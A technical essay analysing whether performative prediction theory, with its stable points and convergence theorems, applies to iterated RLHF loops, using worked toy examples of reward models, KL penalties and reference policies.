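# Where the Performative Prediction Analogy Breaks Down for RLHF Loops

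## Performative prediction and the RLHF loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of fitting a language model to people's preferences. Developers collect judgements on the model's responses, fit a second model that turns those judgements into a score, and train the language model to write responses that score well. Many developers then repeat the cycle, collecting fresh judgements on the newly trained model's responses. Performative prediction, a branch of learning theory founded in 2020, studies predictors whose use changes the data they next learn from. The standard example is a credit score that pushes some borrowers into default. A repeated RLHF loop seems to be another example, because the scoring model shapes the language model, whose responses become the scoring model's next training set. In an appendix to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated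 RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) classify the loop as an instance of performative prediction. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, draw a looser parallel in which the language model is the predictor. Whether the theory applies matters because it includes a theorem on when repeated retraining settles on a stable model, and a precise account of how that model can fall short of the best available.

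### One round of RLHF, and why developers run several

Each round starts from a *policy*, written π, which in reinforcement learning is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Before the first round, the policy has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is ordinary next-word training on good example answers.

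In the simplest format, developers sample two responses to each prompt from the policy and ask a labeller which is better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had labellers pick the best of four responses, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had them rank four to nine. Researchers who want a controlled experiment often replace the labellers with a large scoring model and treat its scores as ground truth.

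Next comes the *reward model*, a function r with parameters φ that gives each response a number. The link between numbers and judgements is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(r_\phi(x,y_1)-r_\phi(x,y_0)\right)}$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers response y₀ to response y₁. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for y₀ gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training picks the φ that makes the recorded labels most probable, by minimising the average of −log P over the comparisons, where P is the probability the formula assigned to the labeller's choice. If the reward model scores y₀ two points above y₁, the loss on that comparison is 0.13 if the labeller chose y₀ and 2.13 if they chose y₁. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every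 response's score doesn't change the probabilities.

Then the developers train the policy against the reward model, commonly with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves the policy in many small gradient steps. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\; r_\phi(x,y)\;-\;\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

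The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference policy, which in the basic recipe is the SFT policy. Without the penalty, training would push the policy toward odd text that the reward model overrates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the policy. A response that has become twice as likely as under the reference contributes about 0.69. The coefficient τ sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each unit of KL. Most RLHF papers call this coefficient β, but β means something else in performative prediction.

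The penalty slows that process but doesn't stop it. The reward model was trained only on responses from the old policy, few of which deserved a high score, while policy training favors responses that score highly. The reward model therefore ends up grading text unlike its training data. Wolf and colleagues could measure the damage because their "labeller" was a 7-billion-parameter scoring model, which they could run at any time to get the true score. After one round, once the policy had moved about 200 nats of KL from its starting point (a nat is the unit of KL under natural logarithms), its true score collapsed to below zero. Policies from the fourth round stayed above zero at the same distance.

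Repeating the loop as a deliberate remedy goes back to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They had noticed that their reward models grew less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a shortage of data in that range. So they trained the best policy they could, collected new comparisons on its responses, mixed these with the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture, a cycle they could repeat indefinitely. To check that the gain didn't just come from having more data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and equal-sized datasets. One dataset held about 44,000 comparisons from the original collection. The other held about 15,000 of those, 15,000 on responses that an earlier reward model had selected as the best of several, and 15,000 on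 responses from the iterated policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence for fresh, higher-quality data, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the loop itself and how much from the responses the reward model selected.

Developers can choose how many comparisons to collect in each round. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a textbook version in which each iteration adds one prompt with two responses to the dataset and refits the reward model on all the data so far. A company paying crowdworkers will collect thousands of comparisons before refitting.

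The experimental evidence on whether such loops settle is mixed. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and found that the gap between the reward model's score and the true score kept narrowing. Most of the improvement came by the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained at the end. Gauthier and colleagues simulated thousands of much smaller rounds, with an artificial ten-dimensional "response" in place of text, and found that a loop with a small reward network stayed far from the best achievable behaviour. Using a larger network largely removed the problem, as did keeping all the old data. Because the results depend so much on the set-up, a general theory of retraining would be useful.

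### Predictors that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020, revised 2021) introduces the theory and opens with the example of a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default. An applicant with a high predicted risk gets a high interest rate, which makes repayment harder and default more likely. Applicants also react to the scoring. If the score depends on the number of open credit lines, people will close some before they apply. In both cases, the population the bank now faces differs from the one it used to train its model.

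Let φ be the parameters of the bank's model and z be one data point, which consists of an applicant's features and the outcome. The theory centers on the *distribution map* D(φ), a function from the parameters of a deployed model to the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The bank usually doesn't know this function and can only sample from D(φ) by deploying a model with parameters φ and observing the resulting data.

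The most important assumption Perdomo and colleagues make about the map is that it stays fixed over time, so deploying the same model in two different years produces the same distribution of applicants. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) calls the map "stateless", and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes the environment as reacting to every model as if it were the first one deployed. Real borrowers remember earlier models, and later work adds maps with memory. But the restriction was deliberate. Older research on "concept drift" allowed data to shift for any reason, and Perdomo and colleagues argue that this generality kept it from arriving at a common language or objective. Letting the deployed model alone determine the data gives retraining something definite to converge to.

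Let ℓ(z; φ) be the loss of model φ on data point z. Since the model that causes the data and the model under evaluation need not be the same, the basic quantity takes two arguments. The *decoupled risk* is the expected loss of a model φ′ on the data that a model φ causes:

$$\mathrm{DPR}(\phi,\phi') = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\phi)}\;\ell(z;\phi')$$

Setting the two equal gives the *performative risk*, PR(φ) = DPR(φ, φ), the loss a model suffers on data of its own making. Ordinary machine learning has a single notion of the best model. Here there are two:

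$$\phi_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathrm{DPR}(\phi_{\mathrm{PS}},\phi) \qquad\qquad \phi_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathrm{DPR}(\phi,\phi)$$

The left-hand formula defines a *stable point*. If the bank deploys φ_PS and collects the resulting data, φ_PS is the model with the lowest loss on those data. The right-hand formula defines an *optimal point*, the model with the lowest performative risk, where each model's loss is measured on the data that deploying it would produce.

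An example adapted from the biased-coin example of Perdomo and colleagues, with borrowers and specific numbers, shows how they differ. Each loan applicant has a single feature X, equal to +1 if they have missed a payment before and −1 if they haven't, and the two groups are the same size. The bank predicts a default probability of ½ + φX. The true probability is ½ + 0.2X + 0.25φX, where the last term is the effect of the interest rate. The further apart the bank's predictions for the two groups are, the further apart their true default rates become. These default rates are unrealistically high, but they keep the arithmetic simple. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, coded 1 for default and 0 for repayment.

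When the bank deploys φ, the parameter that best fits the resulting data is 0.2 + 0.25φ. At a stable point, this equals the deployed parameter, so φ = 0.2 + 0.25φ, which gives φ_PS ≈ 0.267. The bank then predicts a default rate of 76.7% for people with a missed payment, which matches their actual rate. The optimal point minimizes the performative risk, ¼ − 0.4φ + 0.5φ², which gives φ_PO = 0.4. There the bank predicts a default rate of 90% for the same group and only 80% default, but its average loss is 0.170, compared with 0.179 at the stable point.

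A miscalibrated model can achieve a lower loss by changing the data it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split any change in performative risk into *learning*, which is doing better on the existing data, and *steering*, which is shifting the data to make it easier to predict. Suppose the bank switches from the stable point to 0.4. Its loss on existing borrowers rises from 0.179 to 0.197. But the switch also pushes the two groups further apart, which makes their outcomes easier to predict and lowers the loss to 0.170. The bank has improved its forecasts by making people with a missed payment default more often. The theory's definition of "optimal" considers only the loss, not whether borrowers are better off.

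A stable point is also easier to recognise than an optimal one. To check for stability, the bank only needs to refit on its current data and see whether the new model beats the old one. Optimality depends on what would have happened under every other model, and Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that establishing it can mean exploring the whole distribution map. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because none of the data the bank sees there contradicts its model.

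### When retraining settles down

What organisations do in practice is retrain whenever the data shift. Perdomo and colleagues idealise this as *repeated risk minimisation*:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathrm{DPR}(\phi_t,\phi)$$

In each round of retraining, the bank deploys φ_t, collects the data it causes, and finds the exact best fit to those data, which it deploys in the next round. If the bank starts at its optimal point of 0.4, retraining moves it away, to 0.3, then 0.275, then 0.269, converging to the stable point at 0.267. The distance to the stable point shrinks by a factor of four each round.

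Their main theorem gives conditions under which this always happens. Suppose the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, and the distribution map is ε-sensitive. If εβ/γ is less than 1, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining from any start approaches it at a linear rate, meaning that the distance shrinks by at least a fixed factor every round:

$$\|\phi_t-\phi_{\mathrm{PS}}\| \;\le\; \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{t}\|\phi_0-\phi_{\mathrm{PS}}\|$$

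*Sensitivity* is a condition on how the world responds to the model. It requires the distance between D(φ) and D(φ′) to be at most ε times the distance between φ and φ′, so that similar models cause similar data. The distance between distributions is the Wasserstein or "earth mover's" distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand, this is how far the sand must travel, on average, to turn one pile into the other. In the loan example, ε is 0.25. Jessica, in *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, doubts that real settings always meet this condition. If a slightly updated model clashes with what its human overseer expects, the overseer may stop trusting it and decide everything alone, so a small change in parameters would cause a large change in the data.

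*Smoothness* and *strong convexity* are conditions on the loss. A loss is β-smooth if moving a data point or the parameters a small distance changes the gradient (the direction and strength of the pull on the parameters) by at most β times that distance. This limits how much a change in one borrower's circumstances can move the model. Strong convexity requires the loss to curve upward everywhere at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature γ. The loss then has a single minimum, the best fit, and a modest pull moves it only modestly.

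The proof combines these assumptions. Take two models a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the loss differ by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature γ, the two best fits are then at most βεd/γ apart. If εβ/γ is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about maps that shrink distances, guarantees that they all converge to a single point. In the loan example β and γ are both 2, so the guaranteed factor is 0.25, which exactly matches the fourfold shrinkage above.

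Exact distributions and exact fits are an idealisation, so Perdomo and colleagues also treat the case where the bank sees only a finite sample each round. With enough data and a limit on ε half the original one, retraining reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable point with high probability and stays there. They also show that if the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too abruptly with the data, every stable point lies close to every optimal point, with a gap that grows in proportion to ε/γ.

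Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is dropped. Strong convexity is the striking case, because in ordinary learning its absence does little more than slow learning down. Suppose φ ranges from −1 to 1, the outcome y always equals εφ, and the loss is βyφ, which is linear in φ. Zero is a stable point. But from any positive start, y is positive and the best fit is −1. That makes y negative, so the next best fit is 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. Violating a condition removes the guarantee of convergence but doesn't by itself rule convergence out, so a loop with εβ/γ above 1 may still converge.

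### A loop with no stable point

That example has a stable point, but retraining never reaches it. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with no stable point. The parameter φ lies between 0 and 1, the loss is (y − φ)², and the outcome y is 0 if φ is at least ½ and 1 if φ is below ½.

We can read φ as a published forecast of how jammed a road will be, from 0 (empty) to 1 (jammed). If the forecast is ½ or more, all drivers avoid the road and it is empty, but if the forecast is lower, they all take it and it jams. After a forecast of 0, the road jams, so retraining raises the forecast to 1. The road then empties, so retraining lowers the forecast to 0, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. No forecast reproduces itself, because the data are always entirely 0 or entirely 1, on the other side of the ½ threshold from the forecast that produced them.

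An optimal point still exists. A forecast φ of ½ or more leads to an empty road and a loss of φ², which is at least ¼. A forecast below ½ leads to a jam and a loss of (1 − φ)², which is more than ¼. The optimum is therefore ½, with a loss of ¼, while the alternating forecasts incur the maximum loss of 1 every round. A forecaster who started at ½ would move away from it at the first retraining, because the data it produces are all zeros.

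The problem here comes from the distribution map, not the squared loss, for which β and γ both equal 2. Moving φ from just under ½ to ½ shifts the whole distribution from 1 to 0, so no finite ε can bound the ratio of the shift to the change in φ. If drivers instead respond gradually, with congestion falling continuously from 1 to 0 as the forecast rises, a stable forecast must exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the argument for this to economists of the 1950s. A continuous line from the top left corner of a square to the bottom right has to cross the diagonal where the forecast equals the outcome. Retraining may still not reach that stable forecast. If congestion falls along a straight slope centred on ½ and steeper than 1, a forecast of 0.49 produces an outcome on the other side of ½ and further from it, and retraining swings wider each round until the forecasts again alternate between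 0 and 1.

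## The idealised loop in which the analogy holds

Wolf and colleagues fit iterated RLHF into the theory by treating the reward model like the bank's credit model above. "Deploying" a reward model means training a policy against it. The policy then generates responses to the prompts, so each φ leads to a distribution D(φ) of prompts and responses, and the developers fit the next reward model to judgements on those responses. The definitions of stable and optimal carry over, so a reward model is stable if training a policy against it, collecting judgements and refitting returns the same reward model. Wolf and colleagues infer that a stable reward model would not be over-optimised, since it would still be the best fit to the text that the policy had learned to produce.

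They add that the loop resembles *strategic classification*, in which people change their own features to get a better decision. In Perdomo and colleagues' version, an applicant with features x chooses new features x′ to maximise the benefit of the bank's decision minus the cost of changing from x to x′. In policy training, the reward model's score corresponds to the benefit and the KL penalty to the cost. For a simulation with credit data, Perdomo and colleagues chose a benefit that is linear in the features and a cost of ‖x′ − x‖²/2ε. The applicant's best choice is then x′ = x − εφ, and two credit models a distance d apart produce populations εd apart. The easier it is to change features, the more sensitive the distribution map is. The KL coefficient τ has much the same effect, but developers choose τ, whereas a bank can't decide how hard it is for people to close a credit line.

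The convergence theorem requires an ε-sensitive map, but Wolf and colleagues write that policy training with PPO makes the map "generally not ε-sensitive", because a small change in the reward model can change the optimal policy a great deal. They conclude that linear convergence is not guaranteed, though developers could adjust the loop to bring it closer to the theorem's conditions. Their reason is consistent with either a map with a large but finite ε or a discontinuous one. It is also possible that, in an actual PPO run, the data are not a function of φ at all. An idealised loop helps to separate these three problems.

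### What has to stay fixed

D(φ) is a function only if training against the same reward model always leads to the same distribution of data. In the ideal loop, developers measure the KL penalty from the same SFT policy in every round. They train each policy to the maximum of its objective, so the starting point and the number of steps do not affect the result. The prompts come from the same distribution in every round, and the probability that labellers prefer one given response to another does not change between rounds.

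Gauthier and colleagues similarly assume one distribution of prompts, one true utility function behind the labels and one base model as the reference. They note that practical algorithms may instead measure KL from the previous round's policy, and that their formula for how the policy steers the reward model holds either way. The choice of reference does matter for the distribution map, because if the reference is the previous policy, the policy that results from φ also depends on that previous policy, and φ alone no longer determines the data.

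These conditions determine the data that φ causes, but determining the next reward model requires three more. The developers must have unlimited judgements, so that they fit D(φ) itself and not a random sample from it. There must be a single best fit, which a neural reward model may not have. And the developers must train on the latest round's data alone, because repeated risk minimisation doesn't use older data. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling the data from every round, which departs from the ideal loop.

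### The policy at the exact optimum

With a fixed reference and a positive τ, the policy objective has a known solution:

$$\pi_\phi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(r_\phi(x,y)/\tau\right)}{Z_\phi(x)}$$

Here Z_φ(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is standard in the RLHF literature. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), for example, gives it as background and then solves it for the reward. That step leads to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to preference data without training a separate reward model.

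The same rearrangement proves that the solution is correct. The formula implies that r_φ equals τ log(π_φ/π_ref) + τ log Z_φ. Putting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

$$\tau\,\mathbb{E}_x \log Z_\phi(x)\;-\;\tau\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second subtracts zero when π is π_φ and a positive amount otherwise, so π_φ is the only maximiser. The ideal D(φ) is therefore a function, because each reward model leads to one policy, one distribution of responses and, with fixed prompts and labellers, one distribution of judgements.

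Under this formula, if one response scores τ points more than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by e, about 2.7. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, because Z_φ cancels it out. Wolf and colleagues used a τ of 0.0001 by default, so a one-point lead multiplies the odds by e to the power 10,000. The exact optimum would put almost all its probability on the highest-scoring response. The penalty does little to prevent this, since it subtracts only 0.02 points of reward for 200 nats of drift.

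### How far a change in reward moves the policy

Suppose a refit changes the score of every response by at most δ. *Total variation*, half the sum of the absolute changes in response probabilities, is a natural measure of how far the policy moves. It is 0 if the old and new policies are identical and 1 if they have no possible responses in common.

Let h(y) be the change in the score of response y, and let the reward change gradually from r to r + h as a number s goes from 0 to 1. Differentiating the formula for the optimal policy gives

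$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\pi_s(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\tau}\,\pi_s(y\mid x)\left(h(y)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}h\right)$$

A response gains probability if its score rises by more than the average, and it gains faster when τ is small. Adding up the absolute changes and halving gives a rate of total variation equal to 1/(2τ) times the average distance of h from its mean. Since h lies between −δ and δ, that average distance is at most δ. Over the whole path,

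$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_r,\pi_{r+h})\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{2\tau}$$

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves a bound with the same constant for training with an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability widely. The bound treats text as a sequence of token choices with discounted future rewards, and it reduces to δ/(2τ) when the whole response counts as one choice. It also applies to the KL penalty, because that penalty equals an entropy bonus plus a term τ log π_ref in the reward. This term is the same before and after the refit, so it cancels in the difference between the two rewards.

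To get ε from this, suppose that moving φ by a distance d changes no score by more than Ld. Each data point contains two independently sampled responses, which at most doubles the total variation, to Ld/τ. The labels add nothing, because they depend only on the prompt and the responses. Sensitivity is measured in earth mover's distance, which is at most the total variation times B, the greatest distance between any two data points. B is finite if prompts and responses have a maximum length. The ideal map is therefore ε-sensitive with ε = LB/τ. It is a function, and it is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

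That multiple can be very large. At a τ of 0.0001, a score change of 0.0002 brings δ/(2τ) to 1, and a bound of 1 is vacuous because total variation never exceeds 1. The true change can be almost as large. If a refit raises response A's score by 0.0002 and lowers response B's by 0.0002, A can go from 0.0002 points below B to 0.0002 points above it. With a reference policy that favors neither, the probability of A then rises from 12% to 88%. The reward model's predicted preference between the two changes by only a hundredth of a percentage point, far too little to notice in its accuracy on held-out comparisons.

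### A loop with two styles of response

A toy loop shows what this steepness does over repeated rounds. Responses are either long or short. Let f be +1 for a long response and −1 for a short one, and let the reward model be r = φf, where the single parameter φ is the preference for long responses. The reference policy writes both styles equally often. Labellers score each response numerically and consider both styles equally bad, worth −a. The developers fit φ to these scores by squared loss. Gauthier and colleagues also begin with this simpler kind of fit, to a true utility for single responses, before extending it to pairs.

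By the formula above, the odds of long against short are exp(2φ/τ), so the average value of f is tanh(φ/τ). This S-shaped function runs from −1, when every response is short, to +1, when every response is long. The loss of a new parameter φ′ on the resulting data is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(\phi' f + a)^2=\phi'^2+2a\,\phi'\tanh(\phi/\tau)+a^2$$

and it is smallest at

$$\phi'=-a\tanh(\phi/\tau)$$

This is the retraining map, and its minus sign makes φ change sign with each retraining. When φ is positive, the policy writes mostly long responses, and the labellers score them badly. The reward model can lower its score for long responses only by making φ negative, which raises its score for short ones. The next policy then writes mostly short responses, the labellers score those badly too, and φ turns positive again.

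Whether these swings shrink or grow depends on τ. With a = 1 and a starting value of 0.5, the parameter develops as follows.

| Round | φ at τ = 2 | φ at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | −0.245 | −0.762 |
| 2 | 0.122 | 0.909 |
| 3 | −0.061 | −0.949 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.956 |

At τ = 2 the loop converges to the stable point at 0, where the policy writes both styles equally often. At τ = 0.5, zero is still a stable point, but unless the loop starts exactly there, it settles into a cycle between about +0.957 and −0.957. The policy then alternates each round between writing 98% long responses and 98% short ones.

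The switch occurs exactly at the convergence theorem's threshold, εβ/γ = 1. In this example β and γ both equal 2 and ε is 1/τ, so εβ/γ is 0.5 at τ = 2 and 2 at τ = 0.5. It equals 1 at τ = 1, where the slope of the retraining map at zero is −1.

Anyone who checks the reward model only on the data used to fit it could easily miss the cycle. After each refit, the model's average squared error on those data is 0.08, compared with 1 for guessing 0 every time. Once the developers train a policy against it, its error on the new responses is 3.75.

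The example also qualifies the inference that a stable reward model isn't over-optimised. At the stable point, the reward model scores every response 0, although each is worth −1. These scores are only the best fit a one-parameter model can achieve. The model does get the difference between the styles right, and the policy depends only on that difference.

The cycle depends on an artificial restriction: the reward model cannot score both styles badly. If it had a second parameter, a constant added to every score, the first refit would set the constant to −1 and φ to 0, and the loop would stop changing. This works even when 98% of the responses are long, because with unlimited data the remaining 2% are enough to determine both parameters. Direct comparisons of a long response with a short one would also remove the cycle. Labellers who think the two equally bad would choose each half the time,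 and the Bradley–Terry fit would return φ = 0 whatever the policy had written. Most RLHF uses comparisons, so the example does not predict how a real loop will behave. But it does show that a loop can meet every condition for D(φ) to be a function, have a stable point, and still never reach it.

### What happens without the penalty

As τ falls toward zero, the curve tanh(φ/τ) gets steeper until it becomes a step. At τ = 0, the policy picks the response with the highest score. Xu studies this case, the map from a reward function to its optimal policy. The optimal policy changes continuously if one response is best and stays best under all small changes to the reward, but it can jump if two or more responses tie for best.

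The proof adds an arbitrarily small bonus to the reward for one of the tied responses. That response is now the only best one, so the optimal policy must always choose it. A policy that always chose a different tied response switches completely. A policy that split its probability equally among m tied responses moves by (m − 1)/m in total variation, which is one half for two responses and close to 1 for many. The highest achievable reward rises by no more than the bonus, so a developer who watches only the average score would see almost no change.

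In one of Xu's examples, which also concerns length, a reward for correct answers alone makes short and long chains of reasoning tie whenever they reach the same answer. Adding a slight penalty on length makes the shortest chain the only optimum, so the optimal policy drops the longer ones entirely. Xu argues that ties are common in language, where many wordings are equally good, and that they explain why a language model's style sometimes changes abruptly after a minor change to its reward. Apart from a perturbation experiment with several reward models, Xu's evidence is mostly published failures reinterpreted in these terms. A neural network's scores can take almost any value, so exact ties are probably rare. Near-ties are more plausible and have much the same effect, because a small refit can reverse the order.

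Ties cause two problems for the distribution map. In the two-style loop with τ = 0 and φ = 0, both styles score 0, so every mixture of long and short is optimal and D(0) is undefined without a rule for breaking ties. Under any such rule, the map still jumps at zero, because the optimal policy writes only long responses for every positive φ and only short ones for every negative φ. The rule also determines whether the loop has a stable point. If it splits ties evenly between the styles, zero is stable. If it assigns all ties to long, any φ of zero or more leads to a refit of −1 and any negative φ to a refit of +1, so no value reproduces itself, as with the road forecast.

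A positive τ solves both problems. Xu describes the KL penalty as a tie-breaker because it selects the optimal policy closest to the base model, and proves that an entropy bonus makes the policy unique and Lipschitz in the reward. But a positive τ also makes the policy follow the reward model less closely, so the policy still produces some responses that the reward model scores lower. If the reward model scores long responses +1 and short ones −1, the optimal policy writes short ones 27% of the time at τ = 2, the setting that made the toy loop converge, compared with 2% at τ = 0.5.

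### Too sensitive or not a function

The reservation about ε-sensitivity therefore needs rewording for exactly optimised policies. With a positive τ and scores that vary smoothly with φ, the map has a finite ε, but it may be far too large for the theorem, which needs ε below γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point exists for any finite ε, provided the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters are confined to a closed, bounded region. When ε is too large, only the guarantee that ordinary retraining will find this point is lost.

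Less abrupt retraining can sometimes find it anyway. Suppose the developers of the two-style loop at τ = 0.5 move φ only halfway from its old value to the new best fit:

$$\phi_{t+1}=\tfrac{1}{2}\phi_t-\tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(2\phi_t)$$

Because tanh(2φ) lies between 0 and 2φ, the distance from zero at least halves every round, and the cycle disappears. A starting value of 1 becomes 0.018 after one round. Perdomo and colleagues analyse a similar procedure, in which the learner takes a single gradient step per round. Their condition for guaranteed convergence is stricter than the one for full retraining, and this loop converges even though it violates both.

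More recent work deals with steep maps in general. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that the original analysis does not cover maps that are continuous but respond strongly to the model. It cites earlier work showing that natural learning procedures, such as taking gradient steps as new data arrive, still reach a randomised form of stability, in which the learner deploys a model chosen at random from a collection. The number of deployments grows as a power of the accuracy required, which is a serious drawback if each deployment is a full round of RLHF. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2026 result of this kind by Farina and Perdomo that makes no smoothness or sensitivity assumption about the map. The remaining instability shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number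 of rounds.

Even a result that general assumes a map from the deployed model to its data. Suppose developers train twice against the same reward model and get a policy that writes 70% long responses the first time and 40% the second. The reward model alone then doesn't determine the data, however smooth or gentle the response to it. The definitions of stable and optimal both refer to D(φ), so neither is defined here until we specify what else to hold fixed or what to average over. Raising τ doesn't help if the two runs stopped at different distances from the optimum, and neither does moving φ in smaller steps.

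## Warm starts and optimizer settings

Two training runs against the same reward model can produce different policies if they start from different policies or use different learning rates. In the ideal loop, the reference policy is fixed and optimisation is exact, so this cannot happen. In practice, some developers deliberately change the reference policy, and no run reaches the exact optimum.

### When the reference is the previous policy

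In the two-style example, let z be half the log-odds of a long response over a short one. A policy with z = 0 writes both styles equally often, a policy with z = 1 writes 88% long responses, and the average of f is tanh z. With a fixed reference at zero, training against φ puts the policy at z = φ/τ. If the developers instead measure KL from the previous round's policy, the formula for the optimal policy still applies, with that policy in place of π_ref, and the result is

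$$z' = z + \phi/\tau$$

The reward model now determines how far the policy moves, and where it ends up depends on where it was.

This example uses the loop in which labellers consider both styles equally bad (a = 1), with τ = 0.7. Both versions below start with a policy that writes the two styles equally often and a reward model with φ = 0.5.

| Round | φ, fixed reference | φ, last-policy reference |
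|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | −0.613 | −0.613 |
| 2 | 0.705 | 0.161 |
| 3 | −0.764 | −0.067 |
| 4 | 0.798 | 0.029 |

In the first round of both runs, training gives a policy that writes long responses 81% of the time, and the refit gives φ = −0.613. Training against −0.613 from the fixed reference then gives long responses 15% of the time, while training from the previous policy gives them 42% of the time. The data differ even though the reward model, KL coefficient and labellers are identical and both runs reach their exact optimum, so D(−0.613) has no definite value until we know the previous policy.

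The fixed-reference loop ends in a cycle between about +0.829 and −0.829, while the last-policy loop converges to zero. The new reward model pushes toward short responses, but the last-policy loop overshoots less because it starts from a policy that favors long ones. Near zero, each round multiplies z by −1/τ in the fixed-reference loop (−1.43 here) and by 1 − 1/τ in the last-policy loop (−0.43). The fixed-reference loop therefore converges for any τ above 1 and the last-policy loop for any τ above ½, while both cycle if τ is below ½.

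Applying the update t times shows how much the policy carries with it:

$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_1(x,y)+\dots+r_t(x,y)}{\tau}\right)$$

Every past reward model counts as much as the latest one. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the special case in which the reward never changes, and treats this accumulation as a benefit. A strong penalty keeps each round's problem easy to solve, and the policy still approaches the best achievable reward. Its shortfall after t exact rounds is at most (τ log C)/t, where C is the average number of samples the base model needs to produce a best response. In an RLHF loop, however, the reward model changes, and the errors of its early versions, which are usually the least reliable, also accumulate.

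### Where a last-policy loop can rest

Suppose labellers find long and short responses equally good, so that every refit gives φ = 0. With a fixed reference, the policy then moves to an even split, but with a last-policy reference it stays where it is. A policy that writes 90% long responses stays at 90%, and the same holds for every other value of z, so a single reward model is compatible with a continuum of data distributions.

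Where the last-policy loop ends up depends on its history. Suppose an unlucky sample of comparisons gave the first reward model a φ of 0.3, and every later reward model has the correct value of 0. At τ = 0.5, the first round moves the policy from an even split to 77% long responses. The fixed-reference loop returns to an even split in the next round. The last-policy loop stays at 77% permanently, and checking the reward model won't reveal a problem because its φ is correct by then.

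A general condition lies behind this. The last-policy update leaves a policy unchanged if, for every prompt x and every response y that the policy can produce,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\tau\right)}{Z(x)}$$

Dividing both sides by π(y | x) gives r(x, y) = τ log Z(x), and the right-hand side doesn't depend on y. The policy can therefore stop changing only if the reward model gives the same score to every response the policy can produce for a given prompt. With a fixed reference, the policy can stop changing even when scores differ, because the KL penalty can offset the difference. But a policy that has stopped changing under a last-policy reference is identical to its reference, so the penalty is zero and can't offset differences in scores.

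The condition concerns the scores, which may not match what the responses are worth. Suppose long responses are worth −0.5 and short ones −1.5, and the developers fit the one-parameter reward model to those values by squared loss. The best fit is φ = 0.5 − tanh z, which is zero when 75% of the policy's responses are long. At τ = 2, the last-policy loop settles there, and the reward model scores both styles equally even though long responses are worth one point more. If the developers fit the model to comparisons instead, it recovers the one-point difference, with φ = 0.5 in every round, and the policy never settles. After ten rounds at τ = 2, 99% of its responses are long, compared with 62% under a fixed reference.

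A policy that writes only long responses also meets the condition, since it produces no other responses that could score differently. It would stay that way even if short responses were far better, because the update multiplies their probability of zero and gets zero. Neural policies don't assign exact zeros, but a response with a probability of one in a billion won't turn up in a few thousand samples, so training on samples can't directly make it more likely.

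### Training that stops before the optimum

With a fixed reference and exact optimisation, a warm start is harmless, because every run ends at the same policy. The guarantee fails if the run stops early. Suppose each round starts from the last round's policy and covers only a fraction k of the distance to the optimum:

$$z' = z + k\left(\phi/\tau - z\right)$$

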